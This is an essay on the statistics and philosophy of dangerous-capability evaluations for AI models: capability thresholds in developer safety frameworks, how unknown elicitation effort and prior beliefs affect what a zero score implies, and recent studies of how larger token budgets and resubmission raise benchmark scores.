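# Can dangerous-capability evaluation results be objective when elicitation effort and priors are unknown?

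## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the statistics needed to read them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run them, as do independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR and the security firm Irregular. The results influence whether a developer releases a model, who gets access to it and what safeguards apply to it.

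Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities with proxy tasks, which are safer exercises meant to call on the same skills as the harmful act. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the work into four steps. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer has to respond, for instance by holding back the release or by stopping training until it has dealt with the risk.

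### How a score becomes a decision

The response is supposed to follow a rule that the developer wrote beforehand. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers in the industry commonly name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then check whether a model has any of them. A capability level of this kind is called a capability threshold. Most of the 12 companies in the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set such thresholds and compare evaluation results with them.

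OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

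OpenAI relies partly on judgment to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It runs automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would indicate that the model may have reached the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but the framework's High and Critical levels were still in use in November.

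On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in its model Astra, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had declared the threshold reached and planned to limit advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers at first. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that this score was contaminated, meaning that Astra might have seen the test's material in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser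 and a hardened operating system and chained them into working attacks.

Findings that a model has not reached a capability threshold get less attention but matter at least as much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (which Anthropic calls CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic reasoned that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. When Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November, the blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed the decision.

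Anthropic also reported "not reached" for another threshold, on AI speeding up AI research, which thezvi thought was plainly wrong. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. Anthropic had used a sustained doubling as the yardstick in its September card. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers close in capability to the released one.

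A developer that finds its model has not reached a capability threshold can go ahead without the safeguards that the threshold would have required. This decision assumes that if evaluators cannot make a model do well on the proxy tasks, the model probably lacks the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this assumption usually goes unstated. Whether it holds depends a good deal on how the evaluators tested the model.

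### Elicitation

A model's score on a task depends on elicitation, which is everything testers do after training to bring out the model's best performance. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some common techniques: prompting the model to plan or to split a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, picking the best of many candidate answers, and using "agent scaffolds", which are programs that run the model in a loop so that it can act, see the result and try again. Elicitation effort is the amount and kind of elicitation that testers apply in a given test. It has several dimensions, so a team might allow the model many attempts but give it few tools.

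A 2024 case shows how much the test set-up can change an evaluation result. The security tests in CyberSecEval 2 include buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of these in the original tests. A separate effort, Project Naptime, then put the same model in a new scaffold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that the model then exploited 71% with a single attempt at each, and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had taken the 5% as a measure of what GPT-4 Turbo could do in any set-up would have badly underestimated it.

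Not every model and task will show a jump like that, and this one involves an old model. Developers do allow for the problem. OpenAI, for example, tries to match what a determined attacker could get out of a model by using the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. It still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

### Twenty tasks and no successes

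In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a new model 20 network-attack tasks, and the model solves none of them. The published report gives the score and concludes that the model has not reached the developer's cyber threshold. It does not mention how many attempts the model had at each task, which tools it could use, or whether the developer spent an afternoon or three months on the scaffold.

The numbers are not far-fetched. OpenAI's V8 test for Astra had 20 items. In tests of the later GPT-6.2 models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the 15 hardest cyber challenges all went unsolved. (OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical all the same, so a row of zeros need not decide the verdict when there are successes elsewhere.)

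Some notation makes the invented case easier to handle. Write n for the number of tasks and k for the number of successes, so that here n = 20 and k = 0. The ceiling success rate, θ, is the share of tasks that the model would solve under some stated reference level of effort. The realised share, r, is the fraction of that ceiling which the effort actually applied brings out. It lies between 0 and 1. The success rate under test, p, is then

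p = θr

The GPT-4 Turbo figures show how θ and r depend on the reference effort. The original testers got p = 0.05. If the reference effort is the Naptime scaffold with one attempt per task, θ = 0.71 and the testers' realised share r was 0.05/0.71, or about 0.07. If it is the same scaffold with several attempts, θ = 1 and r = 0.05. The ceiling θ is therefore meaningless unless the reference effort is stated. Later work supplied θ for GPT-4 Turbo, so r could be calculated, but the report in the invented case gives neither.

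### What 0 of 20 implies about the tested success rate

Suppose that the 20 tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and that the model has the same chance p of solving each, independently of the rest. (Real tasks differ in difficulty and resemble one another, so 20 of them usually carry less information than this assumes.) The probability of exactly k successes is then

P(k | p) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

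where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k tasks succeed. With no successes, all of this shrinks to (1 − p)^20. Read as a function of p, with the result held fixed, the expression is the likelihood: the probability that each candidate value of p gives to the result that the testers actually got.

| Success rate under test, p | Probability of 0 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
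| 13.9% | 5% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 0.08% |

A model that solves one such task in twenty would come away with nothing more than a third of the time. A model that solves three in ten would almost never do so. The usual way to turn this into a bound is to ask how large p could be before a score of zero becomes a 1-in-20 event:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So the 95% upper bound on p is about 13.9%. The quick approximation 3/n gives 15%. The "95%" means that if the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the bounds computed this way would be at or above the true p. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 13.9%. That claim would also require a prior distribution for p, which is discussed below.

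More importantly, the bound limits only p, the success rate under the effort that the testers applied, and not the ceiling θ. Suppose a model would solve every one of these tasks under the reference effort, so that θ = 1, but the testers elicit only a tenth of that success rate. Then p = 0.10, which is well within the bound, and a model with the highest possible capability on this test would score 0 of 20 about one time in eight. Running more tasks could tighten the bound on p, to about 3% after a hundred failures in a row, but it would still not bound θ.

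### Priors, odds and the unknown effort

Calculating the probability of a hypothesis from a result requires a prior, which is the probability someone gives the hypothesis before seeing the result. The posterior is the probability they give it afterward. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. One hypothesis is that the invented model is incapable (θ = 0), and the other is that it is capable, meaning it would solve a fifth of the tasks under the reference effort (θ = 0.2). We assume for now that the testers applied the full reference effort, so r = 1.

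An incapable model scores 0 of 20 with certainty. A capable one does so with probability 0.8^20, or about 0.0115. Dividing 1 by 0.0115 gives a likelihood ratio of about 87, which means that the result is 87 times more probable if the model is incapable than if it is capable. The rule for updating is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A reader who began at even odds ends at 87 to 1 for "incapable", or a 1.1% probability that the model is capable. A reader who began 80% sure that it was capable had odds of 1 to 4 for "incapable". Multiplying by 87 gives about 22 to 1, or a 4.4% probability that it is capable. The same evidence has narrowed the gap between the two readers from 30 percentage points to about 3. Likelihood ratios are attractive because people who disagree about the prior can still agree about what the test contributed.

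In this example, though, their agreement depends on assuming r = 1, and nothing in the report supports that value. Statisticians call r a nuisance parameter, meaning an unknown quantity that affects the data but is not the quantity of interest. The incapable model scores zero whatever the value of r. For the capable model, the probability of scoring zero is (1 − 0.2r)^20, which rises from 0.0115 at full effort (r = 1) to 1 at no effort (r = 0). The same score of 0 out of 20 can therefore give a likelihood ratio anywhere from 87, which is strong evidence that the model is incapable, down to 1, which is no evidence.

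Can anyone interpret a dangerous-capability evaluation result without relying on their prior beliefs about the model or their assumptions about the testers' effort?

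## What it would mean for a result to be objective

People who call an evaluation result objective may mean any of four things:

- The result is about the model and not about the test set-up, so other reasonable prompts or tools would have led to the same verdict.
- Other competent evaluators would get the same result if they repeated the test.
- Readers can interpret the result in the same way whatever they believed about the model beforehand.
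- The result does not depend on what the evaluator wants or values.

In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2015) complain that people often argue about objectivity without saying which meaning they intend. They cite the historian Allan Megill's distinction between "absolute" objectivity (representing things as they really are) and "procedural" objectivity (following rules that do not depend on the individual researcher). An evaluation can follow such rules exactly and still misrepresent the model.

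### Reproducible and still wrong about the model

Suppose a public body writes a fixed script for the 20 network-attack tasks. The script sets the exact prompt, allows one attempt per task, gives the model no command line and switches off the randomness in its answers. Ten laboratories run the script on the same model, and all ten get 0 of 20. The result is highly reproducible, and the laboratories' staff had no room to let their hopes or fears affect the score. Then another team spends two months building a scaffold that gives the model a command line and several attempts per task, and the model solves 12.

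The ten zeros were accurate reports of what the model does under the script, but they did not measure its ability. Because the laboratories had all repeated the same weak test, their ten matching results gave no more information about the ceiling success rate than one would have.

A result can also be hard to reproduce and still show what a model can do. For example, a specialist might improvise with a model for a week and get it to break into a test network once. If she can't tell which of her prompts made the difference and other teams fail to repeat the break-in, her result is barely reproducible. It still shows that the model can do the task, provided she did not supply the crucial steps herself. If she worked for a rival firm that wanted the model to look dangerous, that would be a good reason to check her logs, but a real break-in would still be evidence of the capability.

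A result can also be independent of prior beliefs without being objective in the other senses. The 95% upper bound on the tested success rate requires no prior, so readers with opposite views of the model can both accept it, but it doesn't limit how high the model's capability ceiling could be, which is what most of them want to know.

The script resembles what the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call "mechanical objectivity", the ideal of recording nature without interpreting it. Gelman and Hennig, summarizing this history, write that photography inspired the ideal and that scientists later came to value trained judgment as well, once they saw how much their supposedly objective techniques depended on theory. Elicitation takes a lot of trained judgment, because somebody has to work out why a model is failing and think of something else to try.

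### Can a conclusion be free of priors?

In *Statistical Analysis and the Illusion of Objectivity*, Berger and Berry (1988) accept that experimenters can obtain objective data, but argue that drawing a sensible conclusion from the data sometimes requires subjective input.

Their main example is an imaginary trial with 17 matched pairs of people. One person in each pair takes vitamin C for a cold and the other takes a placebo, and the vitamin does better in 13 pairs. A standard significance test calculates the P-value, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the vitamin did nothing. Here it is 0.049, just under 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. But suppose the investigator had planned to stop once each treatment had won at least four pairs, which happened at pair 17. The same results then give a P-value of 0.021. If she had planned to add 27 more pairs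 in case the first 17 were inconclusive, the P-value is 0.085. The data are the same in all three versions, so the P-values differ only because the investigator's plans do.

Berger and Berry prefer a Bayesian analysis, which ignores these plans but depends on each reader's subjective judgment of how well the vitamin could work if it works at all. Starting from even odds, a reader who thinks it could win at most 60% of pairs ends with a 41% probability that it has no effect, and one who allows for up to 90% ends with 21%. Berger and Berry think this is the better place for subjectivity because readers make the choice themselves and in the open, whereas most readers don't notice that the investigator's plans affect a P-value.

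Someone reading a score of 0 out of 20 has both problems. They must say what a capable model would have scored, much as the vitamin reader must say how well a working vitamin would do. They also depend on knowing the elicitation effort, which the investigators know but the report omits. This omission is more serious than the one in the trial. A Bayesian can ignore the trial investigator's plans because they had no effect on the 17 pairs, but elicitation effort affects which tasks the model solves, so a statistician of either school has to allow for it.

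Berger and Berry concede that large amounts of data often allow reasonably objective summaries. That helps less here, because running more tasks under the same set-up would not reveal the realised share r.

A set of papers from 2006 discussed whether Bayesian analysis could be made more objective. Berger (2006), in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, defended using a formal rule to choose priors that add as little information as possible. He agreed that no analysis is objective in a strict philosophical sense, and he thought a completely coherent objective method for learning from data was unattainable. He thought statisticians could find a best objective procedure for some well-defined problems but would have to settle for a convention in most testing problems.

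Berger's case rests partly on who supplies the opinions. Most of the scientists in a drug trial work for the company that makes the drug, so regulators prefer to keep those scientists' beliefs out of the analysis. In one of his own projects, on fuel-efficiency regulation, objective priors were used for the most politically contentious parameters. AI developers testing their own models are in much the same position as the drug companies.

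On the other side, Goldstein (2006), in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, argued that the subjectivist approach is the only feasible one for many important practical problems. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, regarded all Bayesian work as inherently subjective but wanted its probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often things turn out true. For example, about one in ten of the models that an evaluator calls 10% likely to be capable should prove to be capable. Checking calibration requires a track record, and Barnett and Thiergart observed in 2024 that evaluators had none for their forecasts of future models.

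If evaluators agreed on an objective prior for the realised share r, different analysts' numbers would match, like the ten zeros from the script, but that would not make them right. Berger considers it common and reasonable to give such priors to nuisance parameters, but he has unimportant ones in mind, and after a failed test the answer depends heavily on r. It is also unclear which prior would be neutral, because treating every value of r as equally likely is different from treating every number of hours of scaffold work as equally likely. Berger warns that choosing the scale on which a prior is flat amounts to choosing the prior, while hiding that choice.

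Perhaps evaluators could report results as expert witnesses do. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Berger gives his impression that an expert in an American court may not quote a probability of guilt but may present evidence such as a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which the analyst has used a prior to average over each hypothesis's unknown parameters. The judge or jury then combines this evidence with their other beliefs. An evaluator could likewise report how strongly a score favours "incapable" over "capable" and let readers do the same. For 0 of 20, however, that ratio was anywhere between 1 and 87 depending on r. To report a single number, the evaluator would need a probability for each value of r. Those probabilities would still express a prior opinion, though about the testers' effort instead of the model.

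### Replacing the word

In the version published in 2017, Gelman and Hennig propose that statisticians mostly stop using the words "objective" and "subjective". They would replace objectivity with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and subjectivity with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. They also add stability, which analysts can check by testing whether a conclusion holds with new data and under different reasonable choices in the analysis.

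The fixed script is transparent, impartial and agreed on by everyone, but a claim about the model's ceiling that rests on it corresponds badly to reality. The claim is also unstable, because another reasonable set-up overturns it. Gelman and Hennig warn that generally accepted rules may be wrong for the case at hand. The developer's report of 0 of 20, published without a description of the elicitation effort, already fails on transparency. Gelman and Hennig would not let a statistician set an adjustable constant to 2.5 "just because that is our belief". By the same standard, a team that stops work on its scaffold after three days should explain why three days were enough.

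Robert (2017), in *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, doubts that the new terms will make things clearer to everyday users of statistics, and he does not regard consensus as a necessary virtue. The script's results support him on consensus, since they show that ten laboratories can agree on a bad test. Sprenger (2017), in *Comment on "Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics"*, is more favourable to the terms, because being open about subjective assumptions lets other people criticise them. Sprenger's point seems more useful for evaluations, since readers can dispute the testers' assumption that r = 1 only if they are told about it along with the verdict.

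### Values and the cost of being wrong

Even if everyone agreed on the probability that a model is capable, someone would still have to decide whether it was low enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this makes value judgments part of science itself. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we need far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

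The same reasoning applies to the invented model. Let a needless set of safeguards cost 1 unit and a missed capability cost C units, and let q be the probability that the model is capable. Going ahead without safeguards has the lower expected cost if qC < 1 − q, which means

q < 1/(1 + C)

Assuming full effort, the two readers who started from different priors ended at q = 1.1% and q = 4.4%.

| Cost of a missed capability, C | Highest acceptable q | Reader at 1.1% | Reader at 4.4% |
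|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| 50 | 2.0% | goes ahead | adds safeguards |
| 200 | 0.5% | adds safeguards | adds safeguards |

The score is the same in every row. A developer pays most of the cost of needless safeguards, while other people would bear much of the harm from a missed capability, so the developer may well use a lower C than the public would.

Evaluators could arguably avoid value judgments by reporting only a probability and letting someone else decide what to do about it. Rudner replies that reporting a probability of 1.1% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 1.1%, which brings the value judgment back. His reply is not very convincing, since people can state how confident they are without accepting a further hypothesis about their confidence. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) agrees that critics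 were right to fault Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers because she thinks they must make value judgments for practical reasons. Evaluators are often in that role. When OpenAI or Anthropic announces that a model has not reached a threshold, it has accepted a hypothesis, whatever probabilities its staff discussed beforehand.

Whether this rules out objective evaluation verdicts depends on which values one wants to keep out, and where. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* recounts how philosophers tried to keep values out of at least the justification of scientific claims, until several of them noticed in the 1950s and 1960s that they could not do so completely. In other work that Gelman and Hennig summarise, Douglas distinguishes a ban on using values in place of evidence from a ban on using values at all. She suspects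 that the total ban is hard to achieve and would encourage scientists to hide their value judgments.

Both uses of values occur in elicitation. A developer that doubles its elicitation budget because a missed capability would be catastrophic is using values to decide how much evidence it needs. If it instead stops early because a low score would keep the launch on schedule, it is using values in place of evidence. Outsiders may be unable to tell which use occurred, because the published score doesn't show why elicitation was short. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgments, which for evaluators would include saying why they stopped.

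### The sceptical argument

It is too easy to show that evaluations involve human choices. The philosopher Deborah Mayo complains, in Error Statistics' *(Full) Excerpt of Excursion 4 Tour I* (2019), that platitudes of this kind can pass for strong arguments that everything is subjective. She borrows a comparison from Ian Hacking: if all flesh is grass, then kings are grass, but so are peasants, and we have learned little about kings. A sceptic about dangerous-capability evaluations therefore needs a problem that blood tests and bridge inspections do not automatically share. Unknown elicitation effort is a good candidate, and the argument from it has four premises:

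1. A model's score depends on the testers' elicitation effort as well as on the model's ability.
2. Testers often do not measure their effort, or do not report it.
3. Nobody can infer the model's ability from the score without assuming something about the effort.
4. The score data cannot supply this assumption, so it comes from someone's prior.

Therefore, the ability that anyone infers from the score is not independent of priors.

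The argument challenges objectivity in only one of its four meanings, independence from prior beliefs. It does not dispute the score itself or any claim about the tested success rate. Its conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because the dependence on priors may be slight. An inference can depend on a prior and still come out nearly the same for every prior that a sensible person would hold.

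A defender of evaluations can reply to the premise that scores depend on effort by saying that the dependence is small for some tasks, or that too little effort can only hide an ability, not create one. The premise about reporting describes current habits, which evaluators could change by measuring and publishing their effort.

Barnett and Thiergart support the premise that inference requires an assumption about effort, since they want developers to declare and justify the assumption of "adequate capability elicitation." They think the difficulty of justifying it depends on the threat. For misuse by people, evaluators only need to elicit capabilities at least as well as attackers would. Evaluators can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage shrinks if attackers steal the model or the developer releases its weights.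 For harm that a model might cause autonomously, evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone could show this. Evaluators could instead make a weaker claim, reporting only what the model did under a stated amount of effort.

The premise that the data cannot supply the assumption rests on the equation p = θr. A ceiling of 0.2 with half of it realised predicts the same scores as a ceiling of 1 with a tenth realised. A defender can answer that other data might separate the two cases, such as a test of the same set-up on a model known to have the capability, or a record of how much extra effort raised scores in the past. Gelman and Hennig note that analysts in many fields estimate their priors from past frequencies, and a prior estimated that way is much less personal than a hunch. Without such data, the defender can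 still try to show that the verdict would be the same for every plausible value of r.

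## Elicitation effort and how much it changes a score

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that scores depend on the testers' effort. For example, GPT-4 Turbo scored much higher with the Naptime scaffold. But a new scaffold usually changes several things at once, so we can't tell which one raised the score. Current models may also respond differently.

Testers can put more or less effort into at least eight things:

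| Dimension of effort | What testers can change |
|---|---|
| Prompting | The wording of the instructions, worked examples, advice to plan or to split up the task |
| Tools | A command line, a programming environment, internet access, specialist hacking software |
| Agent software | The design of the scaffold, including how it manages the record of earlier steps |
| Token budget | The cap on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in one attempt |
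| Attempts | The number of separate tries at each task, and of answers within a try |
| Feedback | Whether the model learns that an answer was right or wrong |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on similar tasks, or training that removes refusals |
| Expert labour | Hours from people who can see why the model is failing |

A single number for elicitation effort, such as total cost, would make results much easier to compare, but the same spending can greatly improve performance on one task and not at all on another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared using a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting them among ten shorter ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, splitting raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, splitting made little difference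 on average (62.5% against 65.3%), and the three newest models did worse with it. Neither method is "more effort" in general, and the better choice can also change with the number of tokens available. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that lengthening a run eventually helps less than starting separate ones.

Tokens can't always stand in for expert labour either. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) looked at AI agents that improve other models by training them further. When a task needed a strategy the agent had not started with, it used extra tokens to refine its original strategy. A person who suggested a better one might have helped more than another ten million tokens. But an hour of expert labour isn't a fixed unit, because elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, according to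 the AI Security Institute (AISI).

The realised share r in p = θr is a single number, but it measures what the effort achieved with a particular model on particular tasks, so it does not solve this problem. It may be the same for two completely different set-ups, and it can vary between models tested with the same set-up.

### What counts as having a capability

Since effort has no single scale, a claim that a model "can" do something needs to specify the conditions. The choice of conditions matters most for a model that succeeds only with an enormous amount of compute. This is a realistic possibility. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and made progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

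Does a model have the capability to break into a test network if it succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts, each a billion tokens long? AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports work done with Irregular in early 2026, allows a rough estimate of what those attempts would cost. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's most expensive run cost just under $60. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, and 1,000 attempts about $1.2 million.

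If capability means performance at a stated effort, the model lacks the capability with one attempt at 50 million tokens but more or less has it with 1,000 attempts at a billion tokens. These answers are consistent, and anyone with the money can check them. The ceiling success rate θ works this way. The weakness of this definition is that it leaves open which level of effort a developer should care about.

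Another option is to define capability as whatever a specified attacker could get out of the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that elicitation resources should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". A criminal with $5,000 could afford four attempts with the expensive model and would almost certainly fail. A state agency could afford thousands, though hiring hackers might be cheaper. The verdict on the same model would also change as token prices fell.

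This definition fits the purpose of the tests better, but it requires evaluators to know a lot about attackers. AISI notes that attackers differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. The assessors of the developer's policy scored the policy at 75% on this point and wanted it to explain what resources it assumed attackers to have. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) similarly target the capabilities that plausible amounts of further enhancement would make accessible. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* expresses doubt that the developer of a model with released weights could find a test team to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community".

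A more cautious evaluator might define capability as the best performance over all possible efforts. A model that succeeds only after great effort then has the capability, but so does almost any program. A program that types random characters would produce a working attack given enough tries, and unlimited fine-tuning amounts to training a different model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already judges current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Under this definition, even better tests could not rule one out, because a model that failed them might still succeed with more effort.

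Philosophers have also proposed a conditional account, based on the old idea that a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. On this account, an AI model can do a task if there are some background conditions (a prompt, a scaffold and so on) under which it reliably succeeds across many instances of the task when it tries. "Trying" means only that the model's output is best explained as being directed at the task. Evaluators can check for this by changing the input. If the model is trying to exploit a flaw, its output should change when the flaw changes and stay much the same when somebody rewords the instructions.

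This account handles some awkward cases well. A model that refuses to attack a network is not trying, so its refusals aren't evidence that it can't. Reciting an exploit from training data doesn't count as trying in the relevant sense either, so a model that succeeds this way hasn't shown that it has the capability. For the model that needs a lot of compute to succeed, the verdict depends on how the compute is used. If a single billion-token run nearly always succeeded, the model would have the capability, because the account doesn't limit the resources that the background conditions can include. But a model that fails 999 of 1,000 attempts is not reliable. Even a scaffold that ran 1,000 attempts and picked out any success would find one only 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

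An attacker may need only one break-in, so reliability is arguably the wrong standard for dangerous capabilities. Supporters of the conditional account can accept a lower standard for harmful tasks. A lower standard is harder to reconcile with *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. This definition suits a developer looking for weaknesses to train away, but a one-in-a-thousand break-in would count as noise under it.

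The conditional account helps evaluators decide which failures count, but the limit on effort has to come from elsewhere. The most workable way to set that limit is to specify an attacker and translate the attacker's resources into a definite test set-up. That set-up can then serve as the reference effort for θ, and the remaining question is how far ordinary tests fall short of it.

### How scores respond to larger budgets

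Researchers first tried to put a general figure on gains from elicitation in 2023, estimating that techniques applied after training could be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* explains that this multiple is how much a developer would have to scale up training compute to get the same improvement. METR (2024) then measured gains in agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI's own post-training had added 26 percentage points, while METR's extra work on prompts and tools added less, and the difference was not statistically significant. These models are long out of date and could not work productively for millions of tokens.

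The June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, is much more relevant. It covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers tested six of them (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. They added existing AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

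For the five main benchmarks, every model used the same simple scaffold, alternating between reasoning and acting. The researchers raised the token budget to between 5 and 30 million per attempt. When the record of its work grew too long, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt after three or more equivalent answers in a row. Each model made five attempts per task in each of two conditions. In one, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on the medical test, given a partial score.

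To see what ordinary tests miss, the researchers compared scores at their own budget caps with scores at the budgets other evaluators typically use. The final column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest tested budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
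| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

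TerminalBench appears to have almost no headroom because the researchers raised the token budget so little. Scores were climbing by about 9 points per tenfold increase, but 10 million tokens is only 1.4 times the upper end of the typical range. AISI could report in July that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25% because it started from a lower budget.

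The FrontierMath gain is uncertain. It is based on only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is an average of about 1.4 extra problems solved per model. The variation around that average was nearly as large as the gain, and some of the problems may have been in the newer models' training data.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as levelled off if, at the largest budget, its score was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, none of the six models had levelled off at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. Results were mixed on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Without feedback, five of the six models levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. HealthBench was the only benchmark on which every model levelled off within the typical budget.

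The cybersecurity results matter most for dangerous-capability evaluations. They come from two tests. On the first, a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks in which the model must break into a small system to find a hidden string, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and three of five models were still improving on it at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because the later steps were beyond it. The newest, Mythos Preview, had also levelled off, and was already completing most of them. AISI's earlier *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in tests of seven models released up to February 2026 on this network and a simulated industrial one.

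Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 points with this feedback and 13 without. The feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. Someone attacking a network can often get this feedback just by trying an exploit, but someone following a model's advice on growing a pathogen would have to wait for the result of an experiment.

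The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which. When they scored only the first or last answer in the no-feedback condition, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Part of the measured gain is therefore available only to a user who can recognise a good answer. But the study probably understates what elicitation effort can do, because it involved no fine-tuning, no specialised scaffolds and no experts working on particular failures.

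The researchers also looked up the limits other evaluators had set on these benchmarks, and found that 42 of 61 sources gave no token budget. Readers can't tell where on the curve the scores from those 42 sources lie.

### Long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI and Irregular reported in March that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in cyber tests. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI's July article gives the same proportion for tasks that needed at least 10 million. In a 20-task test like the one in the invented report, 8% is one or two tasks, and a developer with a lower token limit would have recorded them as failures every time.

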